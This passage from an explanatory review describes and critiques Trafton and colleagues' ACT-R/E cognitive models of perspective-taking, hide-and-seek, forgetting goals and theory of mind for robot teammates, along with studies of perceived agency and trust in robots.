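The group then applied a similar model to level 1 perspective-taking, the understanding that another person may see different things. Children can do this by about age two. Level 1 perspective-taking is enough to solve the wrench problem, but not to work out how a scene looks from the other side. Trafton and colleagues compared the model with data that Moll and Tomasello published in 2006 and reported an R² of .99 and an RMSD of 10.2.

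R² measures how closely the model's scores rise and fall with the children's, while RMSD measures how far apart the scores are. If the RMSD is in percentage points, as seems likely, the model matched the pattern almost exactly but typically missed the children's scores by about ten points. An error of that size could matter for a robot that has to decide whether a teammate has seen a warning light. A high R² is also easier to get when there are only a few averages to match. With two, any model that puts them in the right order gets an R² of 1.

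The researchers trained the gaze-following model in simulation and then ran it on an MDS robot, which followed a person's gaze to objects it could see in the room. They give no success rate. They conclude that at least some social behavior can come from spatial abilities and learning by reward. According to *Level-1-visual perspective taking for human and robot avatars* (2025), psychologists are still debating whether level 1 perspective-taking is a social process.

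### Hide and seek without perspective-taking

A good hider has to imagine the room as the seeker will see it. Children have only a rudimentary ability to do this at four, yet three-year-olds play hide and seek. In *Children and robots learning to play hide and seek*, Trafton, Schultz and colleagues proposed that young children instead learn that certain positions relative to objects, such as under a chair or inside a small room, make good hiding places. Hiding behind something should be rare at that age, because what counts as "behind" depends on where the seeker is.

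They tested this on one child, a researcher's daughter, who played 15 games of hide-and-seek at home at the age of three and a half. In the first game she went into another room and closed her eyes. In the second she stood in the open, peeking around a corner. The seeker then suggested that she might not want to hide in the open, and in the third game she got under a grand piano. She hid under or inside something in 12 of the 15 games and behind something only once, when she squeezed between a door and the wall. In the last game she hid under a glass coffee table, so she evidently had not yet learned that people can see through glass. She also could not reliably tell the left and right hands of a person facing her.

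She could do this at five and a half. In ten more games in the same house, she hid behind something seven times, and in two of the games she moved to keep a piece of furniture between herself and the seeker.

The researchers report a chi-squared value of 51.5 for the change between the two ages. This is impossible, because the maximum for 25 games sorted into "behind" and "not behind" is 25. Treating the percentages, 7 and 70, as counts gives exactly the reported value. The change is still large with the real counts, for which Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.002. But that test assumes the games are independent, and they all came from one girl. The games are reasonable evidence that she changed but very little evidence about other children, as the researchers warn.

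Their ACT-R model starts with the rules of the game, a few spatial relations and one usable strategy, which is to close its eyes. When someone tells it not to hide in the open, it looks at the objects around it and marks "under", "inside" and "on top of" as places that are not in the open. It then picks one of these at random and learns from feedback after each game. Within about four games, it learns that hiding inside something works better than hiding on top of it. Like the girl, it will hide under a glass table. It also returns to the same places, because each use raises an object's activation in memory.

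In 2013 the group wrote that the model matched the child's hiding perfectly. According to the original study, it did so only "with some guiding or model tracing", in which researchers steer the model along the path the child took. Without this guidance, the model might learn faster or slower than she did. The match therefore shows that the model can produce her sequence of hiding places, but not that it would be likely to. The model is more convincing as evidence that a child can hide well without perspective-taking, because it learned to hide fairly well without that ability.

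### The robot as hider and seeker

The group ran the model on a robot named Coyote. Coyote had no hands to cover its eyes, so it turned its back to the seeker. The robot scanned the room for colored markers, chose a place, drove there and asked how well it had hidden. A visitor could answer in ordinary speech, for example by saying that the object was too small to hide under.

To make the robot a seeker, the researchers turned off the model's learning and gave it the knowledge to start a game and to recognize a person by a blue shirt. The robot then searched the places where it would have hidden, roughly in order of their activation. It found people this way without any new learning mechanism, even after the researchers moved objects and added others.

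About 60 visitors played with the robot or watched it. The group counted hiding as a success if the visitor had to look in more than one place, and judged seeking by how long adults wanted to keep playing. Some enjoyed it so much that other demonstrations had to be cut short. This is decent evidence that people found the robot fun, but the trials had no comparison robot that searched the room at random or in order. No children took part either, so nobody tested whether the model could predict where a child other than the researcher's daughter would hide.

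A seeker that searches only where it would hide does well against hiders who choose hiding places the same way. This model cannot hide behind things, but the same girl at five and a half hid behind something in seven games out of ten. A robot looking for a sniper would need a model of a much more skilled hider.

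## Predicting what a teammate has forgotten or believes

### Memory for goals

To judge whether a sailor has forgotten an order, a robot needs a theory of how people forget what they meant to do. Trafton's group uses a theory called memory for goals, which the psychologist Erik Altmann and Trafton published in 2002. It treats an intention as an ordinary memory. When people start a step of a task, they store a marker for that step, called an episodic code. The code fades unless they rehearse it or see something that brings it to mind. Fading is useful because the codes for finished steps would otherwise interfere with the current one. After an interruption, though, the code a person needs to resume the task has faded too.

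ACT-R's activation equations can estimate the chance that someone will recall a goal. With the same settings throughout, a goal used once has a 91% chance of recall after 5 seconds, 62% after 15 seconds and 14% after a minute. A robot that knows how long an interruption lasted can therefore make a first guess at whether its partner has lost their place. It should also take into account what the partner was doing during the interruption. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis ran three experiments in which people were slower to resume after longer interruptions and after more demanding ones. Demanding work presumably leaves less chance to rehearse the goal.

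### Losing the place in a story

In *Building and Verifying a Predictive Model of Interruption Resumption*, Trafton, Jacobs and Harrison (2012) tested the theory on storytellers. Thirty-nine people memorized a story like a soap opera plot and retold it to someone working for the researchers or to a video camera. The researchers interrupted half of them partway through. The listener gave no help afterward, and the researchers recorded whether each person asked for help, how long they took to resume and where they picked up the story.

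The ACT-R/E model stores an episodic code for each main point as it tells the story. After an interruption, it tries to retrieve the most active code, usually the latest, and uses it to find the next point. If it retrieves nothing, it asks the listener. If the listener can't help, it keeps trying to retrieve a code, and as a last resort it restarts the story from the beginning. When noise makes it retrieve the wrong code, it tends to repeat an earlier point, because it has no codes yet for later points. People also repeated parts of the story more often than they skipped ahead.

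The model needed help about as often as people did, to within 3%, and its resumption times were typically off by 1.5, presumably in seconds. If each of the 20 or so storytellers was interrupted once, one person makes up about 5% of the group, so the model could hardly have come closer. But a group of 20 is too small to estimate the rate among people in general precisely. If ten of them needed help, that rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

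The researchers then had an MDS robot listen to the story. Of 22 new participants, 11 told it to a robot that ran the model and 11 to a robot that never helped. When the model predicted that a storyteller had lost their place, the robot repeated the last thing the person had said. It helped everyone who seemed to need it, with relatively few false alarms. The participants who got help rated the robot as more natural and more useful than the others did.

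The group with the unhelpful robot provides a cleaner test, because it is hard to say who needed help once the robot has given it. In this group, the researchers could see who got stuck and then check whether the model would have offered help. It would have helped over 70% of those who needed it and nobody who didn't. With only 11 people in the group, that could mean five out of seven. Avoiding unneeded help matters, since a robot that repeated the last sentence after every interruption would help everyone in need but bother everyone else. The participants were also quite unlike the people whose data the researchers had used to build the model. The original storytellers were all women, with an average age of 20, while the robot's participants had an average age of 42 and half were women.

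### Catching a skipped last step

A postcompletion error occurs when someone achieves the main goal but forgets a step that comes after it. A common example is leaving the original in a photocopier. *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors* (Ratwani and Trafton, 2011) gives the example of a US track crew that finished work for the day in January 2005 and left without setting a switch back to the main line. A freight train carrying chlorine ran down the wrong track and hit a standing train, and nine people died.

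Their system was not an ACT-R/E model but a statistical formula, a logistic regression. They chose its inputs on the basis of memory for goals and a related theory of postcompletion errors. One input is whether the person has looked at the button for the last step, which would bring the step to mind. Another is how many times their eyes have come to rest anywhere since the previous step, as a measure of how far the goal has faded. A third input, time, made no significant difference, and the live system left it out. If that system kept the original weights for the other two, the predicted probability $p$ of an error follows

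$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.12 - 5.7L + 0.63N$$

where $L$ is 1 if the person has looked at the button and 0 if not, and $N$ is the number of fixations, or places where the eyes have rested. The researchers set the alarm at a probability of 75%. A person who has not looked at the button reaches that level at the second fixation, and one who has looked at it reaches it only at the eleventh.

The formula came from an earlier study of a ship-ordering task. The researchers first checked it on recorded data from a stock-trading task, in which students filled simulated orders while addition problems kept interrupting them. They did not refit the formula for the new task.

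| Task | Errors the formula caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering ships (30 people) | 15 of 18 | 11 of 208 correct steps |
| Trading stocks (36 people) | 25 of 27 | 37 of 365 correct steps |

The transfer to a new task is impressive. But errors are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate means that many of the alarms are false. In the stock-trading task, 37 of the 62 alarms would have been needless.

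In the live test, 15 people ordered ships with no help and 15 did so with the eye tracker running. When the predicted probability reached 75%, a large red arrow pointed to the forgotten button. People without the system skipped the last step on 17 orders (9.4%), and people with it skipped the step on three (1.7%). The arrow appeared on about 14% of orders. The arrow did not appear for two of those three errors, and in the third case the person made the error despite it.

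One objection is that people have to look at a button to click it, so the formula may just be detecting that they are about to click. Ratwani and Trafton reply that people sometimes look at the button and still forget to press it. That is true, but it doesn't show how much of the formula's accuracy comes from memory and how much from the habit of looking before clicking. This matters less for preventing errors, because the arrow came in time either way. A comparison group that saw the arrow on every order would have been useful. That group might have made just as few errors, in which case the reason to use prediction would be to avoid showing unnecessary arrows, which people might learn to ignore.

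### What Sally believes

A teammate can also be wrong without having forgotten anything, because they missed a change that the robot saw. To allow for this, a robot needs a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others and use them to predict what others will do. Psychologists often test children for this ability with a short play. Sally puts a marble in her box and leaves the room, Anne moves it to her own box, and Sally comes back. Young children tend to say that Sally thinks the marble is in Anne's box, where it really is. A meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues found that children answer correctly half the time at about 44 months.

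In a harder version, a kitten replaces the marble and crawls from one box to the other while Sally is out. She wants to put a piece of fish under the empty box. Since she thinks the kitten is still where she left it, she will put the fish under the other box, where the kitten now is. In an experiment by Leslie and colleagues, only 25% of 16 children aged about four and three-quarters predicted this. When the researchers asked where Sally would try *first*, 71% got it right.

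*A Cognitive Model of Theory of Mind* (Hiatt and Trafton, 2010) describes a model that learns both tasks. The marble's true location is the most active memory, so the model retrieves it first and initially gives it as the answer. A competing rule checks whether Sally knows about the move. If she doesn't, the model sets its own belief aside and selects the most active belief that Sally had a chance to form. The model learns to select this rule more often because it leads to correct answers and rewards.

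For the kitten, the model must also predict what Sally will do. It starts a second, temporary model that has Sally's belief and goal but uses the first model's rules, and takes the result as its prediction. Kennedy, Bugajska and colleagues (2009), in *“Like-Me” Simulation as an Effective and Cognitively Plausible Basis for Social Robotics*, had already used this method in ACT-R/E. The method spares the modeller from writing a separate theory of every teammate, but it assumes that other people would decide as the robot would, which is less safe when the other person is frightened or has had different training.

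The model's improvement with age comes partly from learning and partly from two numbers that the researchers raise as it gets older. One is the chance that it can select another person's belief, which rises from 50% at age two to 80% at 44 months and 95% at 68 months. The other limits the size of the simulations it can run. At 56 months, it can always run a simulation of size 1 but can run one of size 3 only a third of the time. Hiatt and Trafton assigned size 1 to the question of where Sally will try first and size 3 to the ordinary question, and the model matched the 71% and 25%. They call the choice of 3 ad hoc, so this match adds little support for the model.

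For the marble task, Trafton and colleagues report an r² of .51 for the model, against .39 for a regression that predicts children's scores from age alone, and present this as an advantage. As the original study describes it, though, the .39 is the share of the variation in children's scores that is associated with age, and the .51 is the same share for the *model's* simulated scores. The higher figure means that the model's scores are tied to age more closely than children's are, not that the model predicts children's scores better than age does. A model with less random variation would have got a higher figure without being any more like a child. The model's curve does look like the children's, but the researchers decided how much practice counted as a year of life after they had compared the model with the children.

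Other mechanisms may also explain how children learn this. *Modeling the Development of Theory of Mind* (Hiatt and Trafton, 2014) discusses a rival model by Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge. That model learns by retrieving remembered strategies and handles second-order questions, such as what Anne thinks Sally believes.

### Why is she walking south?

The group ran the theory-of-mind model on an MDS robot in two scenarios, a patrol and an office. In the patrol, the robot and a human have orders to go to the south area when they finish their current area. New orders send them west instead. When they finish, the human sets off south.

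In *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind* (Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, 2011), the robot responds by running several hypothetical models of its teammate. In the model where she remembers the new order, she goes west. In the model where she retrieves the old order, she goes south, which is what she is actually doing. The robot concludes that she has forgotten the change and reminds her of it. It can also consider that she has the right information but has chosen an unexpected way to act on it.

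Earlier robots also tracked people's beliefs, but according to Trafton and colleagues, those systems assumed either that a robot can tell exactly what someone knows by observing them or that surprising behavior always comes from different beliefs about the world. A robot that made the first assumption would have noted that the teammate received the new order but could not have explained why she was walking south. ACT-R/E's main addition here is that it allows for forgetting.

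The researchers showed 35 participants videos of a human confederate with three versions of the robot, one for each way of treating a fallible teammate. The participants rated each robot from 1 to 7.

| Robot | Intelligence | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Models its teammate | 6.24 | 5.67 |
| Points out every discrepancy | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| Follows without comment | 2.81 | 3.28 |

All the differences were statistically significant. The significance test is meant for ratings from separate groups of people, and here the same 35 people rated all three robots, but the differences are large enough that this is unlikely to matter. Nearly two-thirds of the gap in rated intelligence between the best and worst robots comes from speaking up at all. The rest, more than a point, comes from the model.

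The participants watched a scripted interaction, and nobody was relying on the robot to get a job done. The experiment shows that people like a robot that correctly works out why its partner went wrong. It does not measure how often the robot would be correct with a partner who wasn't acting, or how people would rate the robot after it wrongly told them they had forgotten something.

### How people judge the robot

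A reminder only helps if the sailor takes it seriously. Trafton and several colleagues later studied when people see a robot as having a mind of its own and whether they then trust it more. They call this perceived agency, meaning that people think something's actions come mainly from its own thoughts and feelings rather than from its surroundings.

In *The Perception of Agency* (2023), Trafton, Frazier and colleagues worked on shortening and validating a scale of perceived agency, and the group published the questionnaire in 2024. The *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* entry in the HRI Scale Database lists 13 items. Some are about whether the robot acts with purpose, can create new goals or treats others as if they had minds. One is about how well the robot would host a dinner party, including planning the menu and cooking.

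Frazier, McCurry and colleagues used an earlier and shorter set of questions in *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots* (2022). They recruited 160 people online and analyzed answers from 122. Each person watched one 30-second video of a wheeled humanoid either behaving politely or breaking a social norm, by cutting into a line or standing too close to someone in an elevator. People who saw the polite robot rated it as more aware of what it was doing (5.83 against 4.88 out of 7) and as acting more intentionally (6.14 against 5.41). On a scale from 0 to 7, they also trusted its competence more (5.71 against 4.61) and its morals much more (5.07 against 3.25).

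Across both groups, perceived agency correlated with trust in the robot's competence at .34 and with moral trust at .24. The researchers varied the robot's manners, not its agency, so the experiment doesn't establish Frazier and colleagues' conclusion that people trust a robot more as they come to see it as having agency. Good manners raised ratings of both agency and trust, which would produce some correlation even if perceived agency had no effect on trust. A rough correction for this, based on the reported effects, lowers the correlations to a little under .3 and about .15. With this many participants, the second could easily be due to chance.

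Frazier's thesis, *Perceived Agency Changes Trust in Robots*, adds a second experiment, which replicated the first and found that people's negative attitudes toward robots did not affect their trust. A more direct test elsewhere, *Agency Effects on Robot Trust in Different Age Groups* (2024), led people to think of a robot as more or less autonomous and found no difference in trust, though its results were preliminary and the participants' ages complicated the comparison.

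### Is ACT-R/E still in development?

The group's recent publications suggest that ACT-R/E is no longer at the center of its work. Trafton, still head of his section, is also a founder of a lab at George Mason University, according to the Human-Robot Interaction Lab's *Team* page. His research on perceived agency continued at least until August 2025, when Frazier, McCurry and colleagues published *The Relationship Between Perceived Agency and Trust in Robots*, which deals with people's impressions of robots and doesn't need a cognitive architecture. Khemlani's 2026 work on video is meant to help intelligence analysts who have too much footage to watch. The group may still use ACT-R/E without publishing on it, so these publications are evidence of a change in emphasis but don't show that the program has ended.

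ACT-R itself is still developing. *Extending ACT-R to Better Support Individual Differences* (Serdiuk and Ritter, 2026) sets out a research plan for the next five to ten years. Individual differences matter for robots because a model with one set of parameters describes a typical person, while a robot works with particular people who may forget more or less than a typical person does.

### Writing a model of a person or learning one

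Trafton's group wrote its models by hand, one rule at a time. The alternative is to record what people do and train a program to predict it. In *Visualizing Eye-Tracking Dynamics for Predicting Human Error in Virtual Reality*, Ghahremani, Niknam and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks, each personalized to one individual, to predict errors from eye movements, and judged the approach feasible. Their method is close to Ratwani and Trafton's, but a network can find useful patterns in the eye movements that no theory of memory would have predicted. It can also adapt to a person who behaves differently from the average.

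People rarely make the mistakes that matter most. Ratwani and Trafton used an awkward interface and repeated interruptions to provoke errors, but in their first experiment they recorded only 18 errors from 30 people. On a ship, it might take a long time to collect enough examples to train a network on one sailor's habits. A hand-built model can make predictions before the sailor has made any mistakes, because its assumptions about memory come from experiments on other people and other tasks.

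A hand-built model can also supply a reason. The patrol robot can tell its partner that the orders changed, since that is the difference between the simulation that fits her behavior and the one that doesn't. If a network gives only an 80% chance of error, the robot has nothing specific to tell her. But with a hand-built model, the robot can consider only the explanations its programmers thought of, and someone has to write new rules for each new job.

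At least one recent hand-built model does not allow for mistakes of this kind. In *Simulation theory of mind for heterogeneous human-robot teams* (2025), each robot keeps a simulated copy of the task controller for every human teammate, so it can tell which parts of the job they are doing and avoid duplicating their work. The method assumes that everyone has complete and identical knowledge of the task's constraints. This assumption is reasonable for dividing up work, but the woman walking south would violate it. The December 2025 editorial *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems* also emphasizes coordination, including how people choose what to tell each other when time is short.

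The two approaches can also work together, as they do in Ratwani and Trafton's formula, where theory determined what to measure and the weights came from data. Another way is to run a cognitive model thousands of times and train a learning program on the simulated behavior, which gets around the shortage of real mistakes. Researchers have begun to try something similar with language models, using an ACT-R model of decisions in manufacturing. A program trained this way would also learn the cognitive model's errors, such as a decay rate too high for the sailor in question, so it would still need some data from real people to correct them.
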